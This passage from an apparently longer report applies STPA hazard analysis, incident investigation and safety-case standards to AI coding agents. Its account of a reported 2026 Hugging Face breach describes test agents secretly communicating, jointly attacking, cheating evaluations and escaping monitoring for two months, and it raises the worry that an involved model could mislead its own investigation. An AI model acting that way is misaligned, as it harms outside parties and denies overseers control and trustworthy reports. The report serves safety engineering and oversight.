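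AI developers can also investigate incidents with methods other than CAST. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and the agent's cognitive errors. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish what the agent did and which safeguards were active, then trace the agent's motives to its training and deployment. It also wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or review them in depth. Knowing the motives would help a developer retrain the model, while CAST would help explain why the company kept relying on a control that no longer worked.

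No company could investigate every incident this thoroughly. In a single report, METR documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. According to the blog Entropic Thoughts' summary of the CAST handbook, investigators can learn more from fewer accidents if they analyse them more deeply. That suggests choosing a few cases that contradict an assumption in the STPA, even if they did little damage.

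### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face contradicted OpenAI's belief that the agents it was testing on cybersecurity problems were isolated. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents had no approved internet access and were not supposed to be able to communicate. About 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' activity went unnoticed for two months.

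OpenAI had an early sign of the problem. ITPro reports that the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service, and that staff investigated and locked the service down without understanding the problem's full scale. This resembles GLS-14, in which a controller gets accurate feedback about the wrong thing. Staff knew about the health of the service but needed to know what the agents were doing.

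If the composite company discovered that its own evaluation agents were not isolated, it would have to revisit much of its analysis:

- The control structure shows one agent, with no links between instances. It would need those links, and a command to stop a whole group, since stopping one instance leaves the others running.
- The list of losses would need harm to outsiders, since Hugging Face was another company.
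- Safety case claims that rely on isolation would lose their support. Claims that treat the agents as independent would lose theirs too.
- Test scores from the same environment would need checking, because the agents were trying to cheat. The card should flag those scores in the meantime.
- The time budget allows 30 minutes for detection. For this kind of activity, OpenAI took two months, so any approval that relied on the shorter figure would have to be reopened.

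Carlucci and colleagues already cite Anthropic's concession that models "will discover unmonitored channels", and their description of the composite company lists communication between instances as a recognised risk. But they included only one agent in their STPA to keep the analysis manageable, so none of its 35 scenario types involves agents working together.

METR's findings are a limited basis for updating an STPA. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI restricted METR's inquiry to the week of the attack and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. A CAST investigation would also need to cover the earlier weeks, when OpenAI's monitoring was failing to notice the agents. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months, but in less depth.

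METR's team also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because it did not have time to read the records by hand. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the team as "not confident" that it would have detected the model lying in its analysis. METR's chief scientist called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. This is another case of H-7, with the system influencing the investigation of its own behaviour. A company should mark findings that depend on such a tool and check the most important ones by hand.

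### Safety cases that change with the system

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed an open research question about when and how to update a safety case after deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pattern for updating one. The top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support it, the developer argues that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that ongoing measurements stay within preset limits. An audit trail shows that someone rechecked and approved the updated case.

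Engineers call these measurements safety performance indicators. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, describes them as a known way to monitor whether the claims in a safety argument remain valid. For the coding agent, one indicator could be the share of stops made within the limit. If that share fell below the set level, the company would treat the late-stop claim as unsupported.

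The Hugging Face incident shows that an indicator based on alerts can look healthy until someone detects the problem. The company also needs planted tests, which give it a known number of problems to find.

When a developer compares two versions, a real drop in the monitors' performance can fail to reach statistical significance. Suppose the monitors catch 90 of 100 staged attacks by the old model and 82 of 100 by the new one. This difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, although missed attacks rose from 10 to 18. Instead of testing for any difference, the developer should set the largest drop it would accept and show that the true drop is probably smaller. Lee and colleagues use this kind of test in another of their patterns, for systems that have no correct answer to test against.

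Comparing each version only with the previous one can also hide a slow decline. If detection falls by one percentage point at each of 13 upgrades, every comparison may look fine, but detection ends up 13 points lower. The baseline should be the last version that went through a full review.

Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a system that helps evaluate government tenders. The example uses their pattern for systems without correct answers, so it does not test their pattern for updates. They also point out that organisations building on another company's model may receive changes without notice. A hospital that built a sepsis assistant on such a model could be relying on a safety case for a version it no longer uses. It would need a contract that fixes the model version or requires advance notice of changes.

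Keeping the documents up to date takes a lot of time when models change every few weeks. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the coding agent's 250 or so scenarios, one full review would take about 42 hours. With an upgrade every four weeks, full reviews would take roughly 540 hours a year, about a third of one person's working time, for one use of one agent. Reviewing only the scenarios under the four unsafe control actions linked to GLS-15 would take about eight hours each time, assuming that each unsafe control action has about the same number of scenarios. Repeating drills and staged attacks would add to both figures.

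Mylius expects some of the work to be spread out, because a company can reuse parts of an STPA across deployments and perhaps products. A company could also run automated tests at every upgrade, review the traced entries by hand, and repeat the full analysis when the agent gets new permissions or an incident contradicts an assumption. If even the shorter review takes longer than the gap between upgrades, the safety case will always describe a model the company has replaced. The company would then have to skip some upgrades for the agents with the most access, or reduce that access until the review catches up.

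## What a common standard would have to specify

If two AI companies each ran an STPA on their coding agents, an outside auditor would struggle to compare the results. Each company would choose its own losses, draw its own control structure and number its own findings, and the two might disagree about when an analysis is finished. A common standard would have to settle these choices, or at least make companies record them the same way. Standards bodies have already done part of this work for other industries, and one standard covers STPA itself.

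### The standards that exist

In March 2025, SAE International, best known for automotive and aerospace standards, published J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). It sets out the terms, steps and deliverables of an STPA in 42 pages. Vernacchia, who chairs the task force, reports in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) that practitioners from more than 47 companies worked on it over five years. Each sub-step, he explains, has objectives, general activities and a list of work products that analysts must document. A companion document, J3187, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), covers how to do the work.

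J3307 sets out what a company must do if it claims to have used STPA, or if a contract or regulator requires the method. The standard itself does not require anyone to use STPA. SAE International's examples of suitable uses include Google Maps, where the system being controlled is purely data, so a company's codebase would fit too.

Industry-specific standards mostly allow STPA. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists more than a dozen standards and guides that refer to it, but describes none of them as requiring it in general. UL 2800-1, a standard for medical devices that work together, mentions STPA as a way to analyse hazards, and a British code of practice on cyber security and safety recommends it. The list also includes IEC 63187, a planned standard for complex defence systems, but the later draft, IEC's *Systems engineering* (2025), names STPA only as an example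 of the methods it does not directly address.

Some standards that are not about STPA are also relevant. ISO 21448 deals with road vehicles that are dangerous although nothing has broken, which is the kind of problem STPA suits. ISO 31000 gives general guidelines on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation. The Object Management Group (OMG) publishes RAAML, a modelling language for risk analyses, and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a data model for safety cases. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act.

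| Standard | Status in late 2026 | Place of STPA |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3307 | Published March 2025 | Required of anyone who claims to follow the standard |
| SAE J3187 | Revised May 2023; appendices added that September | Guidance on how to do it |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition in use; revision at working-draft stage since July 2026 | Allowed; MIT lists it as a method used with the standard's predecessor |
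| ISO 31000 | Guidelines, 2018 edition | No mention; recommends systematic risk identification |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | No mention; the organisation chooses its method |
| IEC 63187-1 | Draft, with publication planned for April 2027 | Allowed, but outside the scope |
| OMG's RAAML | Version 1.0 dates from 2022 | One of several methods it can represent |
| OMG's SACM | Published | Covers arguments and evidence, not hazard analysis |
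| European standards for the AI Act | In preparation | The Act does not prescribe a method |

The European standards concern high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and recruitment tools. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard covers those models. Carlucci and colleagues think advanced general-purpose AI will probably need new standards, even with IEC 63187 in development. They describe the existing proposals as preliminary.

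### Terms and system boundaries

J3307 gives AI developers a ready set of STPA terms, but published work on AI already departs from the usual definitions. Mylius quotes the STPA handbook's definition of a hazard, but his glossary defines it more loosely, as a state that "can" lead to a loss in specific conditions. By that definition, an aeroplane in flight might count as a hazard. His glossary also limits loss scenarios to the causes of unsafe control actions, which excludes cases where a correct command has no effect. If one company used the handbook's definitions and another used the glossary's, they would produce different lists of hazards and loss scenarios for the same system.

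Some STPA terms also have another meaning in AI research. In STPA, control covers any command or constraint, while "AI control" refers to safeguards meant to work even against a model that is trying to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues found that some researchers use "loss of control" only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. They conclude that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU Code defines the term precisely enough for consistent oversight. A standard could adopt J3307's definitions and add the AI terms that J3307 lacks, such as model, agent, instance and deployment.

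Boundaries are harder to standardise. One company might draw its boundary around the agent and its monitors, and another around the whole organisation. J3307 has an appendix on applying STPA at different levels of abstraction, but a standard for all industries can't define where an AI system ends. An AI standard could define a few common cases: an agent that a company uses internally, a product it runs for customers, a model it supplies to other companies, and a model whose weights it publishes. The company would choose one and list anything it had moved outside the boundary, so an auditor could see, for example, that it had excluded the contractors who review alerts.

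### Losses and controllers that nobody may leave out

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to a minimum list of harms. It names four systemic risks that signatories always have to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These are not losses in the STPA sense. Loss of control, for example, is closer to a hazard, because the harm comes from what the uncontrolled system then does. The list would have to name outcomes instead, such as deaths and injuries, serious damage to services outside the company, exposure of confidential data, and loss of human control over the systems that build and test AI. A company could add to the list freely but would have to give a written reason for removing anything.

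This would have changed the coding-agent analysis, whose six losses all fall on the developer. A standard could keep such an analysis manageable by requiring a separate, shorter analysis of harm to outsiders.

For controllers, job titles are a poor basis because companies organise themselves differently. A standard could instead ask who holds each of these powers:

- stopping the system or an instance of it;
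- setting its permissions;
- writing the rules that monitors and filters enforce;
- approving wider use;
- restricting or withdrawing it;
- reporting incidents.

The public record has no named owner for several of these. A standard should allow "nobody" as an answer, because that is useful for an auditor to know and a company without that option would probably invent an owner. Mylius also suggests that a broad analysis could include regulators, incident reporting hubs, computing suppliers and network operators, since their actions could affect how an incident turns out. A standard might require companies to include these groups only for systems that could cause serious harm outside the company.

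### Identifiers and file formats

Mylius's analysis of an AI agent used inside a company also has six losses, L1 to L6. His L6 is the company's loss of operational capacity, whereas L-6 in the later analysis by Carlucci and colleagues is people's loss of control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. Anyone who combined the two sets of results by number would treat these as the same loss. An identifier therefore has to include the developer, the system and the version of the analysis, and nobody should reuse the number of a deleted entry.

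The IEC draft has a numbering scheme for its own requirements that an AI standard could copy. Each requirement has a number of the form REQ_xxx. A requirement may have criteria, numbered CRI_xxx_yy, which are statements that are either true or false. If a criterion is false, the company has not met the requirement. The reverse does not hold, because meeting every criterion may still not be enough. An invented example for the coding agent might read:

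> REQ_014: The developer shall set a longest acceptable delay for every command that stops or restricts the system.
>
> CRI_014_01: Each such command has a limit in seconds or minutes.
>
> CRI_014_02: The record names the person who set the limit and the harm the limit is based on.

Software could check both criteria quickly, but only a person could judge whether the limit was sensible, and the scheme allows for that judgement.

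File formats exist for both STPA analyses and safety cases. Engineers can use RAAML to store STPA entries in a model of the system, and Mylius notes that several modelling tools support STPA, some through RAAML. SAE International added an appendix on STPA and model-based engineering to J3187 in September 2023. Crombie and Byrne found that a modelling tool made it easy to maintain their STPA records and produce tables from them. For safety cases, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is free to use and includes a data model that relates the notation to SACM. It also covers counter-arguments, which a company would need if it entered loss scenarios as defeaters.

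No format in common use connects these files to a system card or a release decision. Specialist modelling tools may also be too much for a hospital building a sepsis assistant. A standard could begin with a spreadsheet with fixed columns, and accept files from modelling tools that export the same columns, which would let an auditor sort and count entries.

### The rule that turns a finding into an entry, a claim or a condition

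Several researchers have published patterns for turning STPA results into a safety case. No equivalent exists for model cards or release decisions, and nothing ensures that the three agree. A company could publish one time limit in its model card, argue for another in its safety case and approve the release based on a third.

One way to prevent this is to keep a single record for each unsafe control action and write all three documents from it. The example below is the record for the late stop, after the company has removed the agent's permission to change live services. It uses the invented figures from the time budget.

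| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Oversight stops an instance too late (UCA-4.3a) |
| Limit | 240 minutes, the time the agent needs to do the fastest remaining harm |
| Latest measurement | 33 minutes, with the date and model version |
| Card entry | Share of stops made within the limit, under H-6 as in the draft card, although the published analysis links this action to H-4 |
| Safety case claim | Oversight stops the agent within 240 minutes |
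| Release condition | The agent cannot change live services |
| Owner | The person who must act if the measurement exceeds the limit |
| Reopen when | The model, its permissions or the monitoring changes |

The standard could require a number, a reason for the number and the name of whoever set it. It could not supply the 240 minutes itself, because that figure depends on what the agent can reach. For findings with no useful number, the record would need a test result or a named person's judgement. The standard could also require an entry or a written reason in every field. An auditor could then search for findings that never reached any document, such as an officer's reluctance to stop a popular tool (GLS-4).

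### Triggers for revision

J3307 includes material on what to do after an STPA. The scope of ISO 21448 extends to the operation phase, and the IEC draft contains requirements on traceability and on managing changes to a system. These give a company a general duty to keep its analysis current, but AI needs more specific triggers because an AI company may replace the model every few weeks. The triggers could be:

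- a new model, or further training of the existing one;
- a new tool, permission or source of data;
- a change to a monitor, filter or sandbox;
- an incident that contradicts the analysis;
- a measurement outside its limit.

Drift has no specific date that could trigger a review, so the standard would also need a maximum interval between reviews. It could require a review before planned changes take effect. After an incident, it could require a corrected analysis within the 15 days that California allows for reporting the incident, so that the company sends both together.

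A full review at every upgrade would be too much work, so the standard would have to permit partial ones. A company might then call every review partial, so it should list the entries it did not recheck and the model version for which each was last confirmed. If most entries were last confirmed several versions ago, a reader can tell that the analysis describes an older system. Companies that supply models to others would also have to announce changes to those models.

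### What counts as an adequate analysis

According to Vernacchia, J3307 covers who should take part in an STPA, facilitators, quality and an implementation plan, and includes an example in an appendix. An auditor could use it to check that a company had done each step and recorded the results. The results could still be poor, because a company could produce every work product for the coding agent from a control structure that omitted the people who write the monitoring rules.

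Analysts also disagree about how to divide up loss scenarios. Crombie and Byrne worked from a list of 21 ways a control loop can fail, such as a command that never arrives, a command that the equipment carries out wrongly or a controller that ignores feedback. Carlucci and colleagues used four broad classes taken from Thomas. Vernacchia mentions a new 2024 approach by Thomas as an example of the developments that analysts should follow. Neither scheme is wrong, but comparing scenario counts from analyses that use different schemes is of little use. The simplest solution is for each company to state which scheme and edition it used.

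An AI standard would have to add quality tests to J3307's deliverables. It could require analysts to give a reason for every combination of command and type of unsafety they left blank, and to involve people who operate the system. The company could also give the analysts documents from before an old incident and see whether they find its cause. Each test takes time, so a standard might require the incident test only for systems that could cause severe harm.

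A common standard could also borrow from ISO 21448, which has separate clauses on evaluating known and unknown hazardous scenarios, so a car maker has to consider the risk from situations nobody has listed. Under a similar clause for AI, a company would explain how it had looked for dangers its STPA didn't cover, for example by releasing the agent to a small group first. The scope of ISO 21448 would transfer badly, because it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, and a coding agent has to withstand both.

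Many companies will want to analyse only their most serious risks. Mylius explains how to do this. Analysts still draw the detailed control structure, but they examine each command only for the ways it could lead to the chosen loss. A standard could accept narrow analyses done this way, provided the company labels them as narrow.

Companies would also need a shared severity scale, because otherwise each could define "severe" to suit its own launch. The IEC draft grades harms, hazards, safety objectives and requirements by a "measure of importance", and J3307 has an appendix on STPA and risk estimation. Neither is a severity scale for AI, which would have to rank the loss of control over a training system far above a short outage.

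### Who reviews the analysis

The IEC draft distinguishes technical, departmental and organisational independence. For the coding agent, the reviewer might be, respectively, a colleague who did not work on the analysis, a team that does not report to the head of engineering, or an outside firm. A standard could require more independence as the possible harm grows, so that a colleague reviews a note-taking tool and an outside firm reviews an agent that can change the systems used to train new models.

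An independent reviewer also needs the skill to find problems. The SCSC standard's staged process for reviewing arguments covers the safety case but not the hazard analysis beneath it. Few people know both STPA and frontier AI, so early reviews would probably need two reviewers, one for each. A common standard would also have to specify who chooses and pays the reviewer, whether the reviewer can see unreleased systems, and what happens when the company rejects a finding. A review is not independent if the company can replace a critical reviewer without telling anyone.

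Software tools need checking too, especially if a language model drafts or reviews the analysis. The IEC draft sets requirements for "enabling systems", which support a system during its life without necessarily helping it to operate. It classifies them by the effect their errors could have and how well people can detect or prevent those errors. Under this scheme, a model that drafts loss scenarios for an engineer to check would be in a lower class than one that decides which scenarios the engineer sees. A developer that uses a model to analyse itself should have to disclose this.

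### Who sees the results

Carlucci and colleagues have proposed a public summary with a fuller file for a designated auditor, but a standard would have to decide which columns of the shared record go in each. Each column could be open to the public, to customers who build on the model, or only to the auditor. The losses, the boundary, the method and the number of open findings could be public by default. Customers would also see the conditions for safe use, and only the auditor would see known ways to get around the monitors. A company that wanted to restrict a column that is public by default would need the auditor's agreement, and the standard would have to protect the auditor's right to disagree in public.

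### Whether to standardise now

Mylius thinks it is too early to standardise rigorously how developers apply STPA to frontier AI. He wants them to analyse several threat models first to learn which details need formal rules. Meanwhile, developers could share analyses and agree on terms, boundaries and control actions, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They could also share ready-made components and use worked examples to write interface documents for each link between STPA and an existing process.

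An interface document specifies what information two groups exchange. For the coding agent, the STPA team might send the evaluation team a constraint that depends on the agent being unable to hide a harmful change from the monitors. The evaluators would return their result and its uncertainty, along with the model version and the date. The document would also name the person who acts if the agent can hide such a change. A page like this would supply most of the information missing from Mylius's tables.

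Mylius compares the shared components to AUTOSAR, a common software architecture for the electronic controllers in cars. It standardises interfaces so that manufacturers can combine parts from different suppliers. He notes that adopters have reported easier software reuse, better interoperability and lower development costs. The title of the survey he cites mentions drawbacks as well as benefits, but he discusses only the benefits.

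The comparison with car makers fits some users better than others. Car makers buy from the same suppliers, so a common interface saves them money. AI companies build much of their monitoring themselves and keep the details private. A hospital that uses models from several developers is more like a car maker, because it would benefit immediately from receiving conditions of use in one format.

A ready-made analysis of the stop command would save each company from working out the same causes of delay, but shared components can also spread mistakes. Every company that copied the published coding-agent analysis would have started without an entry for agents acting as a group, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

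For a company without a structured method, Mylius proposes a pilot with seven steps. In paraphrase:

1. The company chooses one threat model and assigns one or two people to analyse its hazards.
2. They learn STPA, which should take a few weeks for someone who already works in system safety.
3. They interview people who know the system and its deployment, and draw the control structure.
4. They list the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.
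5. Reviewers rank these and compare them with what the company's current techniques found.
6. For each new hazard, the company assesses the impact and develops a mitigation, then repeats the STPA to see how well the mitigation works.
7. The company tracks the cost and weighs it against the new loss scenarios and the severity of their losses.

Suppose a pilot takes 400 hours and finds 20 new scenarios, four of them severe. That is 100 hours for each severe scenario, which a company can compare with the cost of an outage. But a company with poor records of its earlier findings would count more scenarios as new, making STPA look better than it is. Companies would get more from several pilots if they first agreed how to count scenarios and grade their severity. Google's pilot shows that two part-time engineers can do work of this size.

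Outside checks are starting before such pilots have produced results. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California is setting up a registry of auditors. If these auditors have no common standard, each firm will probably invent its own, and companies will have an incentive to hire the firm whose standard is easiest to meet.

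Standards also take a long time to write. J3307 took five years, so an AI version that began in late 2026 and took as long would be ready in late 2031, at least three years after the Illinois audits begin. Work on IEC 63187 started in 2018, and its German edition, DIN's *Systems engineering* (2026), was still a draft in August 2026.

Both sides have a point, but they are mostly discussing different parts of a standard. Mylius's objection applies to rules about how to model an AI system, where a premature choice could lock in a poor control structure for years. It applies much less to definitions, identifiers, record fields and the duty to log changes. Companies could agree on those within months and revise them easily, so that others could compare the results of their pilots. Rules on severity, required controllers and adequacy could wait until there were several analyses to learn from. Until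 then, an auditor could check whether a company had followed its own stated method and acted on the results.

### Whether to name STPA

If a standard names STPA, auditors can check for the deliverables that J3307 already lists. The word "systematic" alone is too vague, because a company could apply it to any workshop that had an agenda. Mylius points out that ISO 31000 has recommended systematic risk identification since 2018, yet he found no developer whose safety framework described a systematic method.

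STPA does not estimate likelihoods and can miss slow drift in daily practice, and there is little evidence that it outperforms other structured methods. Mylius says other systematic approaches might reach results similar to those he got with STPA. Naming one method in law could also discourage people from developing a better one.

The IEC draft instead sets requirements for the outcome and leaves the choice of technique to engineers. An AI standard could do the same while defining the outcome precisely enough to rule out an informal workshop. Any method would have to start from stated losses, show who controls what, examine every command for ways it could be unsafe, consider harm that can occur when no part has failed, and link each finding to a loss. An STPA that followed J3307 would count as meeting these requirements, and a company using another method would have to show how it met them.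 The EU already treats its Code of Practice in much the same way.

The requirements describe STPA almost exactly, so a company that preferred fault trees might reasonably complain that it had no real choice. It could still combine fault trees with a method that examines commands and feedback. That extra work seems fair, because the standard should catch dangers such as an agent carrying out an instruction at the wrong moment.

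### How a standard could become box-ticking

Requirements with true-or-false criteria favour whatever is easy to check. A company can satisfy "each stop command has a time limit" by entering 24 hours for every command. A language model could fill in the whole record overnight, with plausible reasons for every blank. Requiring a process instead, as Leveson prefers, does not avoid this problem, since staff can follow a process without thinking about the system.

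Auditors could reduce the problem by sampling entries and checking them against the running system. For the late stop, the auditor would plant a warning without notice and time the response. If the measures against one in ten of the coding agent's 250 scenarios did not work, a random sample of ten scenarios would include at least one of these about 65% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 96%. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a company would offer its best entries.

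The record could also list the changes made because of the analysis, so that the auditor can question a company that reports 22 unsafe control actions and no changes. A quota for changes would only lead companies to make trivial ones.

Companies tend to treat minimum lists as complete. If the standard names six powers, analysts will look for six controllers and stop. The record should therefore have a separate section for losses, controllers and scenarios that the standard does not mention, and standards bodies should collect these entries when they revise the lists. If an analysis of a new kind of agent leaves that section empty, the reviewer should start with the parts of the system that the lists do not cover.
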